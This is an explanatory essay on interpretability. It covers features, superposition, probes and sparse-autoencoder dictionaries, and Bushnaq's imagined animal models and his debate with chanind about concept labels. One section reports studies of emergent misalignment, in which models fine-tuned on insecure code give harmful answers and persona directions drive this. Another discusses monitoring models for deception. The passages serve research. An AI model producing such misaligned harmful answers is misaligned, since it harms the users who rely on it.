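# Can a fine-tuned model have a notion of something its training data never singled out?

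## The question and the ideas it rests on

Interpretability is the area of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work involves searching the network for concepts, meaning whatever inside it represents "elephant", "France" or "this request is harmful". This search rests on the assumption that a model that handles a category well must contain something that represents that category. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether this is true.

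Suppose a language model, a network that learns to predict how a text continues, correctly answers questions about where elephants live, what they eat and how long they carry their young. Suppose also that all its training text described elephants by a list of ordinary properties, such as being big, grey, long-nosed and mammals, and that no other animal fitted the whole list. The model could then get every answer right by working from the list, and nothing in its training required it to treat "elephant" as anything more than those properties combined. Does it have a notion of an elephant?

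People who agree on every fact about such a model can still answer differently, because they disagree about what having a notion requires. The argument grew out of an imagined model that stores a thousand animals as mixtures of fifty attributes. Newgas, one of the participants, proposed teaching the model a new fact and checking whether old and new knowledge still refer to the same thing. In this debate, "concept" and "notion" both mean whatever inside the model stands for the category. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), instead defines a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent.

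### Vectors, features and circuits

A network computes in layers. For each input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. Real models use thousands of numbers per layer, but this example uses two. The first is size and the second is greyness, both relative to the average animal, so a negative number means smaller or paler than average. An elephant's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a polar bear's is (0.8, −0.6) and a mouse's is (−0.6, 0.8). Size and greyness are attributes, which are properties that many things share.

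A feature is a variable that the model's own computation uses. Greyness is a feature if some part of the network acts on it, not merely because a human observer can see it in the numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found it hard to define a feature satisfactorily and considered three working definitions without committing to any. The elephant debate rests on the simplifying assumption that each feature is a single number for each input. According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later work has refuted the claim that all features are one-dimensional.

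Each feature has a feature direction, the direction in activation space along which its value can be read. The value is the dot product of the activation and the feature direction, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. Suppose the elephant direction is (0.8, 0.6). The elephant then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. The mouse, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which is correct because it isn't an elephant. The polar bear, at (0.8, −0.6), should also score 0, but it scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. This error is called interference, and it arises because the polar bear's direction is not at right angles to the elephant's.

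Three animals now share two numbers, but at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra features at narrower angles. This caused interference, which the network could partly filter out with an operation that turns negative numbers into zero. In the animal example, the filter might subtract 0.3 from every reading on the elephant direction and set anything below zero to zero, leaving the elephant at 0.7 and the polar bear at zero. Elhage and colleagues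 acknowledge that nobody can say how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

In the animal picture, however, the elephant direction consists entirely of attributes. A grey van of the right size would also land on (0.8, 0.6), and the model could not tell it from an elephant. More attributes, such as having a trunk, would separate the two, and a long enough list might single out elephants perfectly, but the direction would still be only a mixture of attributes. A label component would be a part of the elephant direction that no combination of attributes supplies. In the picture, it would be a third number, measured along an axis pointing out of the page and positive for every elephant whatever its size or colour.

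A circuit is a small part of the network that reads some directions and writes others to do one job. One circuit might read the elephant direction and write a direction that makes the word "Africa" more likely. Another might read only the size direction to compute whether something will fit through a door. Both can read the same activation vector in the same layer.

### Probes, interventions and dictionaries

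These directions aren't labelled, so researchers need tools to find them. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activation vectors. It needs labelled examples, and the direction it finds depends heavily on which examples are used. A probe trained to tell elephants from polar bears in the two-dimensional picture will find the greyness axis, because the two animals are equally big and differ only in colour. It will classify every training example correctly, but it will give the mouse a higher elephant score (0.8) than the elephant (0.6).

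Better examples would fix that fault, but a probe can still find a direction other than the feature's own. In *stefanhex's shortform*, stefanhex points out that even when features are uncorrelated, the direction that best classifies examples may not be the one along which the model stores the feature. In that simple case, the difference between the groups' average activations does recover the stored direction. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes detect correlations and can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

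Researchers test for use by intervening, which means changing an activation on purpose and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. For example, they might run a model on "the capital of France is", swap in activations from the same sentence about Italy, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Interventions are much stronger evidence than probes, but they are still hard to interpret in the elephant example. Removing the elephant direction from the elephant's vector leaves (0, 0). The "Africa" circuit then loses its input, as predicted, but so does the door circuit, because the removal also erases size.

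A dictionary is a more ambitious tool. It is a set of directions whose weighted sum is meant to rebuild every activation vector, so that a researcher need not decide beforehand what to look for. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the sum as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation vector, b a fixed offset, dᵢ the i-th direction in the dictionary and fᵢ(x) the strength with which that entry is active on this input. They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with two parts. An encoder turns the activation vector into a long list of strengths, none of them negative, and a decoder turns the strengths back into a vector. Training punishes the SAE for rebuilding the vector badly and also for the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a small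 language model with a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries.

The penalty on strengths favors a dictionary with an elephant entry, whether the model's circuits read that entry or the separate attributes. A dictionary of attributes rebuilds (0.8, 0.6) exactly with two entries, for a penalty of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. A dictionary with an elephant entry rebuilds it exactly with that entry alone, for a penalty of 1. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

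### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Language models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text with less and less error. The loss measures this error. The phrase "nothing in training forced the model to keep elephants apart from their attributes" is a claim about the loss, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to it. The paper tests how sensitive the loss is to changes along the directions a probe uses for a concept, compared with random directions and with those of a control probe that learned arbitrary labels. It covers 12 concepts, such as part of speech, at 19 points in the pretraining of two models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The first clear peak in this sensitivity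 came before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For several concepts, the sensitivity later fell without any drop in probe performance.

That is useful evidence that a concept being readable is different from the loss putting pressure on it. It does not quite cover the elephant example, because the elephant and greyness directions overlap, so the pressure on the elephant direction can come entirely from tasks that need greyness.

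Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, called the base model, on a smaller, narrower dataset. The base model matters a great deal. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), a mathematical study of very simple networks, stresses that fine-tuning begins from a structure that already encodes related tasks. It proves that such a network can learn one feature that was absent from pretraining while keeping the old ones intact, and that the number of examples needed does not depend on how many features the network already has. When there are more features, learning them all from scratch takes more examples.

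Earlier learning can speed up or slow down later learning. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), small networks that had learned addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock face, were then trained on subtraction. A fresh network needed 1,410 passes through the training data. Networks that had learned addition with what the paper calls a concentrated circuit needed 640, and those with a distributed circuit needed 1,540. On a further operation, every pretrained network was slower than a fresh one, taking 1,800 to 2,020 passes against 1,200. What fine-tuning can build on depends on what a model has already learned and in what form. The same fine-tuning data could therefore leave two models with different notions, even if both had answered every question equally well beforehand.

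### Three ways for training data to lack a concept

To say that a model "never learned" a concept from its data can mean three things, and each calls for a different test.

Often only the fine-tuning data lacks the concept, and pretraining covered it amply. In emergent misalignment, the best-known example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task such as writing insecure code may begin to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that models can "infer" general properties of whatever process produced the fine-tuning data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading account, in which fine-tuning amplifies directions for misaligned personas that the model had already acquired in pretraining.

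Checking such a claim requires looking inside the model before fine-tuning and then intervening on what is found. Nadaf (2026) did this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracting a small set of persona directions from a model of 14 billion parameters. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Injecting them into the model without any fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the structure came before the bad data. The evidence is weaker on where the structure came from, since the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, and Nadaf leaves that question open. Blocking the directions also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, not just the general misalignment.

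A concept may also be absent from all the training data, including the pretraining data. Feldhus and Kopf write that a model "likely cannot represent a concept that is absent from its training data". The two-dimensional picture gives some reason to doubt this. A small pale animal that appeared in no text would still have a position in the space, at (−0.8, −0.6), because the model can combine any size with any colour. But no circuit would hold facts about the animal, and whether an unused position amounts to representing something is part of the dispute.

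A probe is of little help here, because one trained on labelled examples of the new animal will easily find the direction, whether or not the model used it before. The proper test is to control the whole training set, withhold the concept and as little else as possible, and then see how the model responds to its first example of the concept. This is hardly feasible for a large commercial model, since few people could say with confidence what its pretraining text leaves out.

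The elephant fits neither case. The model's training data contains many elephants, but always with the same attributes, so no prediction ever depended on telling "elephant" from "big grey mammal with a trunk". More text of the same sort would not help. An input that breaks the pairing can help, such as a small pink elephant, and so can a new lesson that gives the model a reason to treat elephants as a kind. Work on image models shows why a model's grasp of such a distinction has to be tested. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies in which models recognised elephants more by their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such models look competent on ordinary photographs. Only pictures in which hide and shape conflict, or a fish appears without an angler, reveal what they rely on.

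### What a failed search shows

People search models for concepts partly for safety, for instance to monitor a system for signs of deception. When a search finds nothing, the tool may have missed a concept that the model has. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on activations from pretraining text generally had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Someone who used only the first kind might have concluded that the model had no such concept. An SAE can also miss a concept because its dictionary is too small, and a probe can miss one because its examples were badly chosen.

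Alternatively, the tool may be working as intended, but the model may not use the concept in the form the researcher had in mind. This is what happens in the elephant example, and it is the easiest case to misread. A search for a separate elephant component finds nothing, yet the model still answers every question about elephants. In the same situation, failing to find a deception feature would be poor evidence that the model cannot deceive.

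A positive result can be useful even when it is ambiguous. Sharkey and colleagues note that a monitor which cannot tell features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it would flag both, and so would still help to catch the dangerous kind. It would also raise false alarms. An empty result is harder to use when it is ambiguous, because its value depends on knowing in which of the three ways the training data might have lacked the concept and on having run the matching test.

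## Two imagined models that handle animals through their attributes

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret in a real model because nobody knows beforehand what the model's circuits read. In an imagined model, the author can decide what they read. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, described two such models on the forum LessWrong, one in December 2023 and one in April 2025. The earlier model draws animals, and half of its layers work from attributes alone. The later model answers questions about a thousand animals. Some of its circuits read attributes and others read whole animals from the same numbers, which makes it much harder to say what the model's concepts are.

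### The animal-drawing model

A user types "draw me a giraffe". The network's first thirty layers turn these words into fifty numbers that describe what to draw, with numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture using only those fifty numbers. Their rules are purely geometric, so a higher number for tail length gives a longer tail whatever the animal is.

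Bushnaq claims that the later layers no longer "know" what a giraffe is. They have the current settings of furriness, tail length and so on, and every step of the drawing would be the same if the settings had come from somewhere else. The claim covers only the second half of the network. The first half turns the word "giraffe" into the right fifty settings, so one can accept the claim and still think that the network as a whole has a notion of a giraffe.

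He supported it with the example of a unicorn. Suppose the training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers cannot turn the word "unicorn" into suitable settings. A researcher can still make the network draw one by setting the fifty numbers by hand. A stored table with one entry per animal could not do this, because it could return only the animals in the table. Even with just two settings each, the fifty numbers would give 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. To draw a unicorn, though, at least one of the numbers still has to control something like a horn, which the network might have learned from goats or rhinoceroses.

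In the two-number picture, no circuit used the small pale animal's position. The drawing layers do use the unicorn's position, which they turn into a sensible drawing. But the researcher supplies the idea that these settings belong together as a unicorn, and the later layers handle them exactly as they handle a giraffe's. If the model needs no notion of a unicorn to draw one, it is hard to see why it would need a notion of a giraffe to draw a giraffe.

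Bushnaq also gave a reason to expect a network to use numbers like these. Good summary variables vary independently. A gas, for example, can have any combination of temperature and volume, and you can't infer one from the other. Animal names aren't independent, because if the subject of the drawing is a giraffe, it can't be an elephant or any other animal. A list with a separate entry for every animal is therefore highly redundant. Fifty attributes hold the same information in less space, and the network can then apply one set of geometric rules to every animal.

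He still expected an SAE trained on the later layers to return entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", and even for "fat giraffe" if the dictionary were larger. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* applies this worry to a toy network whose four object vectors lie in one plane.

### The thousand-animal model

The second model appears in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong page that collects his contributions. A reply dated 16 April 2025 compared it to a problem Till raised in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024), that an SAE may learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

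The second model is a language model with a thousand animal features, each with its own direction. The features are sparse, meaning only a few are active on any input. All thousand directions lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace of the activation space. Fifty attribute directions span this subspace, so every vector in it is a weighted sum of them. The attributes are dense, since every animal has some size, furriness and tail length.

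The model can therefore describe an elephant in two ways. Write a for the part of the activation vector in this subspace, fᵢ for the direction of the i-th animal and gⱼ for the direction of the j-th attribute. Then

a = Σᵢ cᵢ fᵢ, summed over the 1,000 animals, and

a = Σⱼ bⱼ gⱼ, summed over the 50 attributes.

For an input about one elephant, the animal value c is 1 for "elephant" and 0 for the other 999 animals. The attribute values b are the fifty settings that make up an elephant, and almost none of them are zero.

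Both descriptions matter because circuits use both. Some circuits read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots, and one might combine "cat" with "space" to make rainbows a more likely topic. Other circuits read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room may bother people with allergies. The model uses the same size direction for houses and economies, so a circuit for economic growth might read it too.

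Nothing in the drawing layers responds to a giraffe as such. The thousand-animal model has circuits that respond to the elephant direction, although this direction is still only a mixture of attributes and has no label component. Critics object that such a model does not represent elephants at all.

### Three assumptions about features

Bushnaq built the thousand-animal model to separate three assumptions that interpretability researchers often make together:

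1. Features are scalar. The value of each feature on a given input is a single number.
2. Features are linearly readable. Projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction recovers its value, at least approximately.
3. Features form a dictionary. Multiplying every feature's direction by its value and adding up the results gives the activation vector.

Bushnaq thought that many people took the third assumption to follow from the first two, or even from the second alone. The thousand-animal model is a counterexample, because the first two assumptions hold in it and the third fails. Each animal and each attribute has a single number as its value, and projection recovers that number, with some interference for the animals. Bushnaq did not question the more basic assumption that it makes sense to describe the model as having elementary features at all.

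*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) divides the usual hypothesis about linear features into two claims. Linear representation is the claim that the activations embed the features linearly, and linear accessibility is the claim that a linear operation can decode them. These correspond closely to Bushnaq's third and second assumptions, respectively. In his model, the activations linearly embed the animals and the attributes separately, but not the two sets taken together.

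### Counting the elephant twice

The sum over animals and the sum over attributes each already equal the activation vector a, so adding them gives 2a.

A two-dimensional example shows this, with furriness in place of greyness. Let the size direction be (1, 0) and the furriness direction (0, 1). Elephants are bigger and less furry than the average animal, so let the elephant direction be (0.8, −0.6). An input about an elephant produces the activation vector (0.8, −0.6). A circuit that reads size gets 0.8, one that reads furriness gets −0.6, and one that reads "elephant" gets 0.8 × 0.8 + (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 1.

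Under the third assumption, multiplying these three values by their directions and adding the results should rebuild the vector. The elephant term alone gives the correct vector, 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The two attribute terms together also give it, since 0.8 × (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, −0.6). All three terms therefore add up to (1.6, −1.2), twice the correct vector.

Halving every coefficient corrects the sum. With 0.5 for elephant, 0.4 for size and −0.3 for furriness, the total is again (0.8, −0.6). But the coefficients no longer match the values the circuits read, which are 1, 0.8 and −0.6.

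No other choice of coefficients does better. If the elephant entry has coefficient w, the size entry must have 0.8(1 − w) and the furriness entry −0.6(1 − w) for the sum to equal the vector. The elephant circuit gets its correct value only when w is 1, but both attributes are then zero. They get their correct values only when w is 0, which removes the elephant.

The full model allows more combinations because it has a thousand animal directions, but the same argument applies. If every coefficient equals the value of its feature, the animals contribute a and the attributes contribute another a, so the total is 2a, which is wrong unless a is zero.

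### What goes wrong in a map of the circuits

The wrong coefficients cause problems when a dictionary is used to map the model's computation. Researchers often draw this map as a graph, with one node for each dictionary entry and lines for the connections between nodes.

If the nodes are animals, a circuit that stores a fact about elephants has one line, from the elephant node. A circuit that reads size has a thousand lines, because every animal contributes its own size. Most contributions are small, but together they matter. If the nodes are attributes, the size circuit has one line, while the circuit for cats in space needs about fifty just to pick out the cat.

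Using all 1,050 directions with halved coefficients makes both kinds of circuit look complicated. Each circuit reads one direction, but the graph shows it receiving input from more than one entry. In the two-dimensional example, the elephant circuit should receive 1. It gets 0.5 from the elephant entry, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the size entry and (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.18 from the furriness entry. The total is right, but half of it appears to come from the attributes. The size circuit should receive 0.8, and it gets 0.4 from the size entry and 0.4 from the elephant entry.

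Dictionaries often have more entries than the space has dimensions, so one could reply that 1,050 directions in fifty dimensions are just a larger dictionary. Bushnaq agreed that one dictionary can contain all the directions, but his argument is about their coefficients, and it holds however the encoder chooses them.

Another suggestion is to let the tool pick the shortest description of each input. An ordinary rabbit would be "rabbit", and an especially cute one would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute". This might well make the descriptions more readable, but it doesn't fix the map, because an ordinary elephant input can reach a fact circuit and a size circuit at the same time. Describing the input as "elephant" leaves out the variable that the size circuit reads, while listing its attributes leaves out the variable that the fact circuit reads.

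A researcher could also keep two dictionaries and never add them together. This works in the thousand-animal model, but only because its author specified that there are two dictionaries and which circuits use each one. In a real model, the researcher would have to find out how many dictionaries there are. A researcher who takes this approach also accepts Bushnaq's conclusion, since the features then don't form a single dictionary.

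A more direct objection to the argument is that the animals aren't features. Till requires a true feature to be in its most atomic form, so a mixture of two features doesn't count as a third merely because it is meaningful and affects the output. On that definition, the attributes would probably be the only features, and they form a dictionary without double counting. But then the elephant circuit reads a variable that isn't a feature. Under the broader definition used here, the elephant is a feature because a circuit reads it, and the third assumption fails.

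### Why a thousand animals fit in fifty dimensions

The second assumption holds only if interference between the animals stays small. With a thousand directions in fifty dimensions, some interference is unavoidable.

If the animals' directions are random and have length 1, we can estimate their typical overlap using fifty axes at right angles, one of which is the elephant direction. The squares of another animal's coordinates along these axes add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square is 1/50 on average. The interference on the elephant reading is the coordinate along the elephant axis, so its typical size is 1/√50, or about 0.14.

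An elephant thus scores 1 on its own direction, and another animal typically scores about 0.14 above or below zero. Some of the 999 other animals will score higher by chance, and the highest score should be roughly 0.45. Among all 499,500 pairs of animals, the largest overlap should be about 0.6. If the kind of filter described earlier subtracts 0.5 from each score, the elephant keeps a value of 0.5 and the other animals normally drop to zero.

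The filter works because the animals are sparse, meaning that few of them are in the same activation vector at once. When a text puts several other animals into the vector, their errors add up, but the errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of animals. Four animals typically produce an error of about 0.28, and ten produce about 0.45. Fifty produce about 1, which is as large as the signal from a real elephant, so the model can handle a sentence about a cat and a dog but not fifty animals in one vector.

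The attributes do not need to be sparse. Fifty directions can all be at right angles in fifty dimensions, so the model can read all fifty settings at once without interference. The same subspace can therefore be both an exact code for fifty dense features and an approximate code for a thousand sparse ones.

Because of interference, the derivation of 2a also requires the animal sum to use clean values, 1 for the elephant and 0 for the rest. With the raw readings, the 999 small errors would count as well, and the sum over a thousand random directions in fifty dimensions would come to about 1,000/50 = 20 times the activation vector. For the animals, "linearly readable" therefore means readable up to an error that the circuit must filter out.

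Fifty numbers can distinguish far more than a thousand animals. Garg and colleagues cite classical results on signals in which only k of m features are active at once. If the decoding can be non-linear, the number of neurons only needs to grow in proportion to k log(m/k). With one active animal, going from a thousand animals to a million only doubles the logarithm. The limit is tighter if a single projection, followed at most by a simple filter, has to recover the animal.

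This estimate is weaker for real animals, because they are not scattered at random. African and Asian elephants share most of their attributes, and the overlap between their directions might be 0.95. A circuit holding a fact that is true only of African elephants would read 0.95 for an Asian one, and a filter that subtracts 0.5 would let both through. Directions built from attributes interfere most between similar animals, whose separate facts are also the easiest to confuse. Bushnaq's model depends on the assumption that its fifty attributes keep all thousand animals far enough apart.

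### How realistic the models are

There is some evidence that a few dozen attributes can capture much of the similarity between objects. Hebart and colleagues (2020) used a few dozen dimensions to predict people's judgements of how similar 1,854 objects are to one another. Du and colleagues (2025) did the same for AI models' judgements. Both studies fitted more objects to each dimension than Bushnaq's twenty animals, and the objects were not limited to animals.

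These results make the geometry of the thousand-animal model believable, but predicting similarity is easier than storing facts. A horse and a mule are alike in most respects, so a description of similarity loses little by giving them almost the same settings. A model that has to answer whether the animal can have foals has to tell them apart, and it may do so with further information that rarely affects similarity judgements. The judgements these studies predict are also outputs, which a model could produce by comparing attributes or by using something stored separately for each object. The studies therefore can't show that a layer represents animals only by their attributes.

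The drawing model is also unrealistic because it does only one thing. A language model may deal with animals in one text, Latin verbs in the next and a computer program after that. A code with a separate number for every attribute of every subject would need far more numbers than a layer has, and most of them would be for combinations that never occur, such as a Latin verb's tail length. A language model can avoid this through superposition, since any one text involves only a few subjects. The attributes within a subject can still be dense, so the drawing layers are a plausible picture of one small part of a language model, though not of the whole.

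Bushnaq guessed that the second assumption is mostly correct and the first and third are false. He expected cases like the thousand-animal model to be very common, because language models seem to contain many circuits and he saw little reason for them all to share a dictionary. The guess is reasonable, because circuits in the same layer share an activation vector, but one can read "elephant" from it and another "size" without interfering with each other. However, this argument is about what training would allow, and the imagined model cannot show how often training produces such a case.

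When he described the model, Bushnaq had not seen anyone else question the third assumption. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* links the failures of learned dictionaries to five assumptions: that features have a linear format, that dictionary entries are one-dimensional, that coefficients are sparse, that a representation lies within a single layer, and that the dictionary is identifiable. Identifiability, roughly whether the data determine one correct dictionary, is the closest of the five to Bushnaq's concern. His model poses a harder problem, since a researcher could identify the animal and attribute dictionaries perfectly and still be unable to combine them into one whose coefficients match what the circuits read.

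## The view that a concept needs a label of its own

Bushnaq counted "elephant" among the thousand-animal model's features because some of its circuits read the elephant direction. Another LessWrong user, chanind, disagreed in a reply to Bushnaq's *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis* (2025). He argued that such a model has only attributes, some of which usually occur together. In his view, "elephant" is a name for one such set of attributes, and the model can't represent an elephant apart from that set.

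He argued that a model has a true elephant direction only if it can attach any attributes to the elephant. It should be able to represent a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk and tell it from a tiny, furry, pink rabbit with no trunk. The thousand-animal model can't do this if the two animals have the same settings for all fifty attributes. Those settings determine the activation vector, so both animals produce the same vector, and every circuit that reads it must treat them alike. The model would need a label component to tell them apart.

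No real elephant has a rabbit's body, but language models also learn from fairy tales, jokes and thought experiments. If a witch gives an elephant the exact body of a rabbit, the story may later mention the elephant's herd, and a model that has tracked only the body will predict the rest of the story badly.

chanind compared the elephant to the "red triangle" in Till's account of sparse autoencoders. Suppose a network stores only "red" and "triangle". Because one entry costs less than two under the penalty on strengths, an SAE that sees many red triangles may learn the combination instead of the two parts. For chanind, an elephant entry is the same kind of mistake. A good dictionary would contain the attributes, because they are the units that can vary freely.

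But red and triangle vary freely, since red squares and blue triangles are common. A trunk rarely appears without big ears and great size, so if a unit must vary freely, a trunk is hardly one either. Nothing in the red-triangle example uses the combination, whereas Bushnaq specified circuits that use "elephant". He was willing to let chanind call the attributes the base units, but replied that those circuits would still be hard to understand if described in terms of attributes.

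### The tiny elephant

Another commenter suggested a simpler elephant, the sum of seven attributes: grey, big, trunk, ears, African, mammal and wise. Suppose their directions have length 1 and lie at right angles. A circuit can score any activation vector x by taking its dot product with the sum and dividing by seven, so that an ordinary elephant scores 1:

score(x) = x · (grey + big + trunk + ears + African + mammal + wise) / 7

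If "tiny" is a direction unrelated to "big", swapping one for the other loses one of the seven matches, so the tiny elephant scores 6/7, or about 0.86. If "tiny" is the reverse of "big", the swap also adds a mismatch, which leaves (6 − 1)/7 = 5/7, or about 0.71. Either way, a circuit that holds facts about elephants still responds, and a circuit that reads size still gets the right size.

chanind's elephant is harder. Changing grey to an unrelated pink loses one match, reversing the size loses two, and removing the trunk loses one more. Fur isn't on the list and changes nothing. The score is 3/7, or about 0.43, which a filter that subtracts 0.5 would turn into zero. The rabbit with the same attributes also scores 0.43.

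Bushnaq replied that his model can represent a tiny elephant, because a circuit can read the sum of the elephant and tiny directions and store facts about tiny elephants. Each of the fifty attributes contributes only about 1/√50, or 0.14, to the elephant direction. When the model adds "tiny" at full strength to an ordinary elephant, the elephant and tiny readings are each about 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. Their sum is about 1.72, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary elephant or for "tiny" alone. A filter that subtracts 1.2 would let only the tiny elephant through.

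The same method separates the elephant from the rabbit. Adding "tiny", "furry", "pink" and "trunkless" to an ordinary elephant gives a different vector from adding them to an ordinary rabbit, because each result still includes the animal's own settings. Bushnaq accepted that the model can't specify a rabbit and also give it arbitrary numerical attribute values. For example, a rabbit with "cute" added is cuter than either "cute" or "rabbit" alone. He didn't find this strange, since his own associations seemed to work that way.

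He and chanind meant different things by "the same attributes". The model can tell the two animals apart without a label if attributes are additions to a normal animal, but not if they are the final settings.

Even additions stop working when too many of them go against what elephants are normally like. Each such addition lowers the elephant reading by about 0.14. Three leave about 0.58, but four leave 0.43, which is below the level the circuit needs to filter out other animals. On these rough figures, Bushnaq's model handles a tiny elephant but fails on the one chanind described.

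Bushnaq also pointed out that the model could give the tiny elephant its own point in the fifty-dimensional space, as if it were another species. He called this animal the "exampledon" and stipulated that it only happens to look like a tiny elephant. It could have its own circuits, including some for facts that no attribute covers, such as a commenter's example of a bright purple spleen. This would work for a variety that comes up often in training, but it would work poorly for new ones. Ten yes-or-no variations on an elephant give 1,024 combinations, and a reader can understand most of them the first time they come up.

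Bushnaq's best reply was that no code of this kind can fully meet chanind's demand. Even if every feature has a random direction with no meaningful geometry, at most about seven attributes (√50) can be active at once in fifty dimensions, and fewer if the model also has to compute with them. Seven overlaps of 0.14 add up to about 1 when they all have the same sign.

This answers the demand for arbitrary sets of attributes, but chanind's elephant needs only four attributes. If the directions were random, the four errors would partly cancel, typically leaving a total of 0.28, and the elephant would usually pass the filter. When the elephant direction is made up of attributes, the errors add up, because an elephant is unusual when it has attributes that go against that direction. A label component is also subject to interference, but not systematically most for unusual elephants.

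### When training never separates the label from the attributes

chanind made an important concession. If a label and an attribute always occur together, a circuit may read both, and training will never correct it. His example was a circuit meant to select "elephant" that in fact selects "elephant + grey", because no pink elephant ever came up.

A trunk is a cleaner example than greyness, because other animals can also be grey. Suppose every elephant in training has a label component of 1 and a trunk component of 1, and a circuit multiplies them by weights p and q and adds the results. Any weights with p + q = 1 fit the training data equally well. If both weights start at zero, they receive the same correction at every step and end at 0.5. The circuit then reads 0.5 for an elephant without a trunk and for a trunk without an elephant. With greyness, training would tend to lower q, because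 grey mice would also set off the circuit. But if a filter already removes readings of 0.5, training would no longer have this effect.

A model can therefore have a label component and make little use of it. This is a serious problem for chanind's standard, because two models could both contain the label and answer every training question alike, yet give different answers about the first pink or trunkless elephant. A researcher would have to intervene on the label to find out whether it matters.

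Bushnaq considered the missing label inessential to his example. He proposed a variant with 100 dimensions, where 50 hold the attributes and the other 50 hold a random direction for each animal. This gives every animal a label component, but he expected the same problem with dictionaries.

chanind had asked why a dictionary with one entry per attribute and one per animal label couldn't explain the activations. In this variant, it can rebuild them. The elephant's label and its fifty settings add up to the activation vector, with nothing counted twice. Whether the map of the circuits is tidy depends on what they read. A circuit that reads only the label has one line. A circuit that reads the label and the attributes together, as chanind conceded might happen, has about fifty-one.

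### Bundles, atoms and recombination

In *Family Resemblances* (1975), the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the more attributes an item shares with other members of a category, the more typical people judge it to be. The seven-attribute score likewise measures how typical an elephant is, but an untypical elephant, such as a runt with a damaged trunk, is still fully an elephant.

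The case of the elephant and the rabbit has a parallel in metaphysics. If an object is only a bundle of properties, it is hard to explain how two objects could have exactly the same properties.

Jerry Fodor took the opposite view in *Concepts* (1998), holding that most concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure. The concept of an elephant, for example, isn't built from the concepts of being big and being grey. One of his arguments was that prototypes don't combine the way concepts do. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. chanind's label component resembles such an unstructured concept, since no combination of attributes supplies it. But Fodor thought that a concept is about elephants because it has a lawful connection to elephants, and a spare direction in activation space doesn't have such a connection merely because it is separate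 from the attributes.

chanind's demand for free combination is closer to the generality constraint that Gareth Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Roughly, anyone who can think that *a* is F and has the idea of being G must also be able to think that *a* is G. A model that can represent grey elephants and pink rabbits should then be able to represent pink elephants. Evans's constraint is about what a thinker can do, and it leaves open how. Bushnaq's "elephant plus pink" would satisfy it as long as the reading survived, so the constraint supports chanind's test case better than it supports his remedy.

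### Tags that tie attributes to things

A model also needs to combine things and attributes freely when a text mentions several at once. If it reads about a pink elephant and a grey rabbit, it has to keep track of which colour goes with which animal. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using short passages. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to answer which city Bob lives in.

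They proposed that the model gives each name and its country a matching tag, which they called a binding ID. For the k-th pair in the passage,

name's activation = f_E(name) + b_E(k)

country's activation = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

where f_E and f_A depend on the word, and b_E and b_A depend only on which pair it belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

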